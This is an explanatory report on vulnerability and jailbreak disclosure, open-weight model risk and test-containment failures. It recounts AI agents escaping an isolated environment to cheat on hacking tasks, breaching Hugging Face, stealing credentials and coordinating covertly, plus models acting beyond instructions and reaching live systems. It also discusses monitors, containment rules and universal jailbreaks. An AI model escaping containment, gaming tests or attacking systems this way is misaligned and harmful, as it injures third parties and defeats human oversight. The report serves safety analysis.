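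Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities disclosed to software makers and found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures correct an earlier version that had counted some automatically generated duplicates and repeat reports from the same person, which raised the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

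People who stockpile flaws in secret have reason to keep the ones that are hard to find, while people who report flaws for a reward tend to search the same popular products with similar tools. That probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. This is a problem for a 90-day embargo, because a flaw could be found again well before the embargo ends.

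### What AI-driven searching changes

By April 2026, maintainers of open-source software were seeing many more duplicate reports of security flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a mailing list for open-source security, Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within a few days of each other. In the same thread, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had more than one reporter. Some participants concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

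One reason may be that the searchers are all best at finding the same kind of flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that models most easily find mistakes in how a program handles memory, because the program crashes, which confirms the finding with almost no effort. AI companies therefore concentrate their searches on these flaws.

The table applies Rescorla's condition to the different estimates. Like Rescorla, it favours disclosure by treating every rediscovery as an attacker's.

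| Estimate of rediscovery | p | Secret attacks must do more than this many times the harm of public ones |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, after one year | 5.7% | 16.5 |
| Herr and colleagues, all products | 12.7% | 6.9 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 |
| Samba, May 2026 | about a third | 2 |
| RAND, after 14 years | 40% | 1.5 |

The more often outsiders rediscover flaws, the stronger the case for finding and fixing them, because a flaw left alone is less likely to stay hidden. But frequent rediscovery also makes slow repair more dangerous. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had about 4,460 reports from Anthropic that they were not known to have fixed. If outsiders rediscovered these flaws at RAND's 90-day rate, they would find about 39 during one embargo. At Bagnall's rate for Samba, which has no time limit, they would find nearly 1,500. Many of the finders would be defenders,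 and some of the reports will be mistaken.

A third is also too high for the hardest flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave publicly available models the exact files containing six flaws connected with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested less advanced models on a larger set of flaws that AI had discovered. Eighteen of the 21 flaws that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP programs, while nine of the 11 that no model found were in C, the language of much of the world's operating-system code. Models from different developers together found more flaws than repeated runs of one model, because they missed different ones.

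If a flaw is easy to find, attackers may find it too within days, so only a fast repair helps. Maintainers have more time to repair a flaw that only the strongest model can find, provided that attackers can't use that model.

### How long repairs take

Repairs have not become faster in general. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives companies 120 days to fix a flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median repair took between 96 and 119 days. The median rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 repairs. Chrome's repairs were much faster. In 2026 the median was 36 to 45 days for reports from outsiders and 16 to 26 days for those that named an AI system as the finder.

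Some organizations that find flaws are shortening the time they allow for repairs before disclosure. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has allowed 90 days for a repair and 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and calls the old schedule "clearly insufficient". Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the team will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its own limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic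 is making the change in 2027 because others are now more likely to find the same flaws. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a five-stage OpenAI plan that lets maintainers decide who hears about a flaw first.

The Zero Day Initiative's medians are all just below its 120-day limit, which suggests that companies work to the deadline and might work faster to a shorter one. If they don't speed up, a 30-day limit will mean that flaws become public before they are fixed. Hurried patches can also do damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025, and cites reporting that outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and elsewhere may have come from the rush to patch.

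It is less clear whether attackers have become faster. Silvanovich advises assuming that they can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears, because a model can work out the flaw from the patch. Epoch AI's experiments with Firefox fixes show that this is technically realistic. But *SoK* finds that the time from disclosure to attack has not noticeably shortened. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but that the number of flaws exploited within a month held steady at about 200. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted searches, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. These numbers may rise, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months later, but most flaws that AI finds seem not to have led to attacks so far,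 even where the repair was slow.

Much of the delay now comes before maintainers are told about the flaws. By 2 November, outside firms had confirmed that 6,009 of the flaws found by Anthropic's scans of open-source software were real, but the company had reported only 1,862 findings through that route. It says it lacks the capacity to report the rest as quickly. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In those cases, somebody else had found the flaw while Anthropic's report was waiting.

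Rescorla observed that automatic updates would make disclosure look better by reducing C_pub. Bagnall describes colleagues who seem to spend all their working time planning upgrades of one large system, while their own computers update smaller programs automatically. The repair premise is sound for software that updates itself, such as browsers, but much weaker for volunteer projects and for software that organisations have to test before updating.

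### Repairing a jailbreak

A jailbreak of a hosted model is in some ways easier to repair than a flaw in any of this software. The developer changes the classifier on its own computers, which protects every user at once. Attackers can't study a patch or target users who haven't installed it. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes if a maintainer can fix a flaw without disclosing it, but doubted that anyone could hide the contents of a software update well enough. The developer of a hosted model never distributes the update, so C_pub is close to zero. Finding the jailbreak is then worthwhile even if attackers were unlikely to discover it, as long as the repair isn't too burdensome.

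But repairs are seldom complete, and they can block harmless requests. Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes the flaw, whereas retraining a classifier only makes one kind of request much less likely to get through. After Anthropic's June repair of Fable 5, the technique still worked occasionally, and ordinary coding was interrupted more often. If each repair blocked another 0.05% of harmless requests, 20 repairs would make the model refuse an extra 1% of them, a serious drawback for a product with hundreds of millions of users. These refusals need not keep accumulating, though. When Anthropic later retrained its biology classifier, the number of blocked requests fell considerably.

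The more important question is whether a repair also stops the next jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of pre-launch testing. OpenAI says it mitigated each attack reported to it, but the repairs evidently didn't stop the testers' next attacks.

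Rescorla's question about whether repairs deplete the flaws in a system applies here too. Davies and colleagues needed seven hours to break a model instead of ten minutes because the developers had removed the easy attacks. The testers still broke it, so harder attacks remained. Repairs make a model harder to break, but there is no evidence that they will ever remove every flaw.

One company's repair also protects only its own customers. If the same jailbreak works on a rival's model, the rival has to learn about it before it can fix that model.

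### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

People who find a jailbreak often do not know where to report it, though they usually would for a software flaw. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

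Google points users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that users could mark an answer as unsafe, but could not describe the method that produced it or learn whether anyone had read the report. SpaceXAI gives an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. FAR.AI has personal contacts at several companies, but Gleave says these companies still dispute how serious its findings are, set their own schedules and don't promise to act.

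The official programmes have a different problem, which is secrecy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports only from people they have admitted to a bounty programme, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss any jailbreak without the company's consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Moussouris asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

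The company that receives a report also decides how serious the flaw is, generally by criteria the finder can't see. It has a motive to understate the severity, because it may want to tell customers that its model withstood outside testing. Anthropic's published severity scale partly remedies this, but so far it covers only hacking.

Testers also face legal risk, because trying to extract dangerous answers breaks most developers' terms of use. Many companies promise not to sue people who look for ordinary security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded them from its security programme. Testers can also lose their accounts halfway through the work.

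Anthropic's newest reporting channel avoids most of these faults. After the government's order against Fable 5, the company opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on a date. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains why it differs from the secretive programme for biology. The greater danger of publishing a biological jailbreak may also explain some of the difference.

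### Legal protection and a shared clearinghouse

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two promises to people who test models in good faith: a legal promise not to sue those who follow the company's disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for testing. The second is harder to grant, because account bans are themselves a safeguard and a criminal can claim to be doing research. The paper suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, or that companies could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Vouching resembles the vetted access that companies now give to security professionals.

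Barton-Cooper and Gleave would start by narrowing the non-disclosure agreements. Testers would still keep the prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had repaired the flaw or a set period had passed. Testers could also inform governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their grading criteria, let an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports on all major kinds of harm year-round.

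Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of this. It would receive jailbreaks from vetted finders, grade them on one scale, warn every affected developer at the same time, and set a limited embargo. It would then credit and pay the finder, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took. Some pieces already exist. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center. Several leading developers have also agreed to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

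Google objects that jailbreaks are a poor fit for disclosure programmes because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That fairly describes the general problem, but the June repair of Fable 5 took less than three weeks. Even before a repair is ready, a report lets the developer watch for the technique or restrict access.

Developers have better grounds for demanding some secrecy. A working jailbreak is dangerous until it is repaired, and the answers it produced may be dangerous for much longer. This supports a temporary embargo on the jailbreak and permanent secrecy about the harmful answers, but it doesn't justify hiding that a repaired jailbreak once existed. Legal scholars have suggested that companies are also reluctant to disclose flaws because a record of known dangers could help plaintiffs prove negligence, though companies are less likely to say so in public.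 Legislation could address this by stopping courts from using the fact that a company promptly reported and repaired a flaw as evidence against it.

Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so he has a stake in how this work develops. A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for thieves, because it would hold working attacks on every leading model. Still, it would fill a serious gap in the evidence. Anyone can look up how long software repairs take, but for jailbreaks the public has only a few companies' descriptions of individual repairs, and nobody outside the companies can say how often developers fix a flaw before attackers use it.

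### Open-weight models, where no repair arrives

All of this assumes the developer can still change the model. Nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and attackers can remove its refusals without a jailbreak.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first acted as an attacker might, training gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it used contests in which the player has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

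The altered model did worse in both biology and hacking than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have been slightly more capable in biology, but it was not much better at hacking. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

This is the right kind of test, because it doesn't assume that the model's refusals will survive, and OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers. But the test covers only the training methods available in one summer, and people can keep improving a downloaded model for years with methods and tools that didn't exist when it was released. The comparison with other open-weight models has the same weakness as a severity score based on capability gain, because the baseline rises with every release.

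In *Deep Ignorance*, published in the same month, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model safer to release openly. They removed text about dual-use biology from the training data and then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models had little knowledge of the subjects used as a stand-in for biological threats, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. When the team tried to restore the missing knowledge, the models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, roughly as much as 2,000 books. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after the main training, had mostly failed within a few dozen steps.

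The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore hinders an attacker with good sources less than the test of stored knowledge suggests. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is likely to help least with hacking, because skill at finding flaws grows out of ordinary programming, and removing all code from the training data would make the product useless.

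Later work has not settled the method's limits. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 unsolved problems, from training data to tracking models after release.

### A stricter rule for open release

The difference in repair justifies a stricter rule for open-weight models. Suppose a hosted model and an open-weight model have the same dangerous capability, and a jailbreak exposes the hosted one for 18 days before its developer repairs it. If attackers find the open-weight model useful for two years, they have about 40 times as long to use it. Nobody monitors their use, so nobody will notice and ban them. The developer can't control when this period ends, because it lasts until defences improve or something better replaces the model.

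A developer should therefore judge an open release by what the model can do after a capable attacker has retrained it and given it good tools. This assessment should give no credit for refusals, classifiers or account checks, and should credit data filtering only as far as its effects survive further training and access to outside sources. Because attack methods will improve, the model should also stay below the danger threshold by some margin, with the widest margin for biology, where the harm from a successful attack might be impossible to reverse.

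The main objection to such a rule is that open models have benefits closed ones lack. Researchers can examine them, small organisations can afford them, and no company can cut off a defender during an attack, as Hugging Face found when it relied on GLM-5.2. These benefits should be counted, and they will often be large enough to justify release. Another objection is that holding back a model achieves nothing if an equally capable one is already free to download. That is true for a single release if the two models are equally capable, which the developer should have to demonstrate with both models retrained.

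Under this rule, gpt-oss would probably have passed in August 2025 because its worst-case version was weaker than a closed model already below the threshold. A model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 would fail today, no matter how well its refusals held up in testing.

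## When the testing itself causes harm

To measure a dangerous capability, testers have to let a model use it, usually with the safeguards off. The containment premise is that testers can do this safely. In July 2026, a test of hacking ability at OpenAI turned into a real attack on another company. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had reported incidents of their own.

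### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people upload. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. It did not know whose model was responsible, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own models.

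OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The company wanted to measure the most its models could do so it could choose suitable safeguards, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved.

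OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have had no known solution. Agents (copies of a model working by themselves) that were stuck on these tasks looked for a way to cheat. They got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Most already had the expected answer from an earlier shortcut, but they continued for days because they had read that the graders also checked the method. OpenAI's own graders did not check it, so the attack did not raise the scores.

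METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the others.

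According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and took passwords and four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test, according to the later Hugging Face timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The agents also took over a research cluster at OpenAI, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

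The damage was small mainly because the agents were looking for test answers. They had enough access to do far more. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

Safeguards on other models made the response harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. OpenAI had removed such filters from the attacking models for the test.

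### Nearly eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, but the alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in there affected OpenAI's data. It connected the two events on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

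OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared internal service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed that service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

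OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. But responders had identified the board a week earlier, so the company's main failure was organisational. Nobody with the authority to stop the tests put together the important facts its staff had. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can halt a run.

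OpenAI used automated systems to monitor the reasoning that many of its models write out as they work, but it did not use them in this evaluation. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had already used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitoring techniques.

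The weak containment probably also made the research model more inclined to escape. OpenAI trained it while agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet. In a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment, and the training rewarded some of this behaviour. A developer that trains models in a poorly contained environment may therefore be teaching them to look for ways out.

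### The pause and what followed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and, on 25 July, ended all training and use of the research model. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026).

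It is unclear how much of this was a response to the attack. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it had also found signs that its next model, Astra, was critically capable at hacking. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to strengthen the training infrastructure.

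OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules. A model should no longer be able to reach the internet by breaking through just one barrier. Monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a substantial burden, but a modest one compared with several weeks of delay.

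The public knows less about what happened before and after the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. According to Nolan (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, but the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

The known extent of the problem has also grown. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's accounts. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties and found that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026)). The Hugging Face attack is still the most severe case OpenAI has identified, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other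 third-party impact from misaligned models*.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. Schneier asks why OpenAI faces no charges under US computer crime law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that disabled much of the early internet and for which the graduate student behind it was convicted. One of Schneier's readers replied that intent would be harder to prove here. But without some form of liability, outsiders bear part of the harm from tests they never agreed to.

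### Other tests that got out

Some months earlier, according to Anthropic's safety documentation for Mythos Preview, a researcher had tested an early version of the model by asking it to try to get out of its isolated computer and send a message. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. This failure differed from OpenAI's because leaving the environment was the assigned task. The test showed that the isolation was too weak for the model, and that a model following an instruction may do more than the tester wanted.

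After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. It found that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model had compromised real systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. Four days later, it told Irregular and the organisations it could reach.

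The UK AI Security Institute had an incident between 25 and 28 July, despite the warning from the OpenAI case. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, including proposing a malicious change to a public open-source project. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute's paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had been going on for days.

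Even a low failure rate can add up over many runs. Anthropic's figures, counting each breach once, give a rate of three in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a programme of 10,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one breach. This estimate is rough because the rate depends heavily on how many tests are accidentally connected to the internet and how capable the models are.

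All these incidents happened during capability tests, where the safeguards were at least partly off. Testing whether people can get past a finished product's safeguards is less likely to cause this kind of accident, because its monitoring and classifiers are running.

### Leaks, theft and what testers learn

Testing can also expose sensitive material. Reports of unfixed jailbreaks can leak, and the incidents show that other test material can too. During the July attack, a GPT-5.6 agent copied rows from a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one.

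Testers can also learn dangerous things. Judging whether a model's advice on making a biological weapon would work requires knowing what correct advice looks like, so companies hire specialists. Most of them already have this knowledge, and a few more correct answers add little to the risk. A trial that measures how much a model helps novices is riskier because the novices may become more capable. The 2025 laboratory trial addressed this by using stand-in tasks.

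Unguarded versions of a model are probably the most serious hazard, especially the "helpful-only" ones that Anthropic sometimes tests. These have not been trained to refuse requests, so a thief could misuse one without needing a jailbreak.

The risk grows with the number of organisations that hold a copy of the unguarded version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing lowers the yearly chance of a serious attack through a public model from 2% to 1%. If each organisation has a 0.1% yearly chance of having its copy stolen, and every theft leads to an equally serious attack, ten copies would cancel the benefit. A developer can avoid most of this risk by keeping the model on its own computers and letting outside testers send requests to it. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind the July attack and barred its researchers from using it. The same precaution would be sensible for any unguarded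 version after testing.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Virologists had a similar dispute a decade earlier. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another.

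Supporters argued that the experiments prepare defences. The experiments showed that bird flu could become transmissible between mammals, which some experts had doubted. Health agencies would know which mutations to look for in wild and farmed birds, and this would help them decide which vaccines to stockpile. Such a virus might arise naturally anyway, so it was better for scientists to study it first in a secure laboratory. The argument for testing AI models has almost the same form.

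The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani replied in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). From the record of US high-containment laboratories, they estimated that a laboratory had at least a 0.2% chance per year of infecting one of its workers. If ten laboratories did such research for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would be

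1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%

They cited an estimate that such an infection would have at least a 10% chance of spreading widely. Together these figures imply a nearly 2% risk over the decade of a widespread outbreak, which could become a pandemic that kills millions.

Lipsitch and Galvani also thought the benefits were small. A mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus, so a list of mutations from one strain may mislead people monitoring another, and health agencies sequenced too few samples to act on such a list in time. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that safer research would do more for public health, such as studying single viral proteins, comparing strains that already infect people with strains that don't, and developing vaccines that work against many kinds of flu.

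Fouchier later argued that the general record did not apply to a laboratory with his precautions, and calculated that an accident leading to wider spread would happen less than once in billions of years. The two estimates differ mostly because the two sides disagree about how far to trust precautions to work as designed. OpenAI had also described its test environment as "highly isolated".

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of each proposal before funding. One condition for funding was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, which was close to what Lipsitch and Galvani had asked for.

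### How far the comparison holds

The same condition would be useful for AI. After the attack, OpenAI built a test that gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and simulated infrastructure they could attack to cheat. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs. The test measured the behaviour that had caused the July incident without exposing a real company to attack. A simulation can miss things because a model may recognise it, but it should usually come first.

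The comparison with virology is weakest on whether the danger would exist without the test. If virologists decide against an experiment, the altered virus does not exist unless nature produces it. AI developers mostly build models for other reasons and test them afterwards, so if they cancel the test, the model still exists and nobody has measured its abilities. The comparison fits better when a developer makes a model more dangerous on purpose, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

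Viruses also spread by themselves, whereas OpenAI could stop its models by shutting down the tests. A stolen model would be more like an escaped virus, because anyone could keep copying it.

Unlike a virus, an AI model that is good at hacking can search for weaknesses in its own environment, which makes AI tests harder to contain in one respect. Its successor may also find weaknesses that it missed, so a laboratory's clean record with last year's models is weak evidence that its containment will hold this year. In virus research, past accidents are a reasonable guide to future ones as long as the staff and equipment stay much the same.

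### What containment requires

When isolating a model for hacking tests, testers must assume it will find an unknown flaw in any single barrier. OpenAI's agents escaped through an internet-connected service that many tests shared. Testers can install the software a model needs beforehand and run each test on machines that aren't connected to those used for other tests. They should also check for themselves that the internet is disconnected, since Anthropic and Irregular each seem to have misunderstood what the other had done.

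Monitoring has to run during the test, and whoever receives an alert must be able to stop the test. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a good model because it makes stopping the default. Developers also need a rule for restarting tests. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. Requiring an explanation of the earlier escape first would probably have prevented the attack. According to SecurityWeek, US government agencies have published ten practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, but these are voluntary.

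Limits on the tests would also help. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, and agents that spent more effort on a task pursued riskier strategies. Testers could cap the effort agents spend on each task, remove tasks that have no solution, and reward a model for reporting that it is stuck. They could also stop measuring once a model has clearly crossed a capability threshold, unless a more exact result would change the safeguards.

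Testers face a circular problem because they need to know how capable a model is before they can tell what containment it requires. The best way around this is to test smaller or earlier versions first and strengthen the containment before each step up. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it resumed training at a smaller scale before restarting its largest run. If the results suggest that the next version could defeat the strongest containment available, the developer should not build that version until the containment improves.

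A developer should also refuse to build a capability just to test it if the result cannot change its decision. Suppose a company already intends to give no one access to a model's help with making viruses more transmissible. Training a version to be as good as possible at this would create something worth stealing without affecting that decision. The gpt-oss experiment was easier to justify because outsiders could have done similar training once the weights were public, and a bad result could have stopped the release.

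## How developers decide: the release of GPT-6 Astra

The decision premise is that test results are useful only if someone acts on them. It is hard for outsiders to check whether developers do, because they rarely announce releases they have abandoned. In the best-documented case so far, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for hacking on 1 September 2026 and released it to the public two days later.

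### How the companies' rules work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The April 2025 version has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development of one that reaches Critical.

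A model is Critical at hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Neither threshold rules out a release. OpenAI has to hold a model back only if its safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses this and makes a recommendation, but management decides. The framework gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but objects that it barely specifies how much assurance the safeguards must provide and so "isn't much of a commitment". The framework was least specific about Critical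 models, because OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards they would need. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had.

The first version's written rule was stricter. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the danger remaining after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower, below "high" and "critical" (OpenAI, 2023).

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this exception drew criticism at the time. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The exception follows from the prevention premise. OpenAI did not rely on the exception for Astra, and argued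 instead that the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work in much the same way, requiring a set of safeguards for each threshold. Since February 2026 it has relied more on published risk reports, in which the company argues that the overall risk from its models is acceptable. Anthropic's leaders would consider a delay if they thought that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If a rival catches up, the first of these two conditions is no longer met.

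Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, defines "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case, which an internal governance body must judge adequate before general release. Google recommends these measures to the whole industry, and its own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do. All three companies make the final decision internally and allow for competitors' behaviour.

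### From the first warning to the release

Late on 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its latest tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slower until the right safeguards were in place.

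On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety research to the more secure systems first, and wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It made the changes partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

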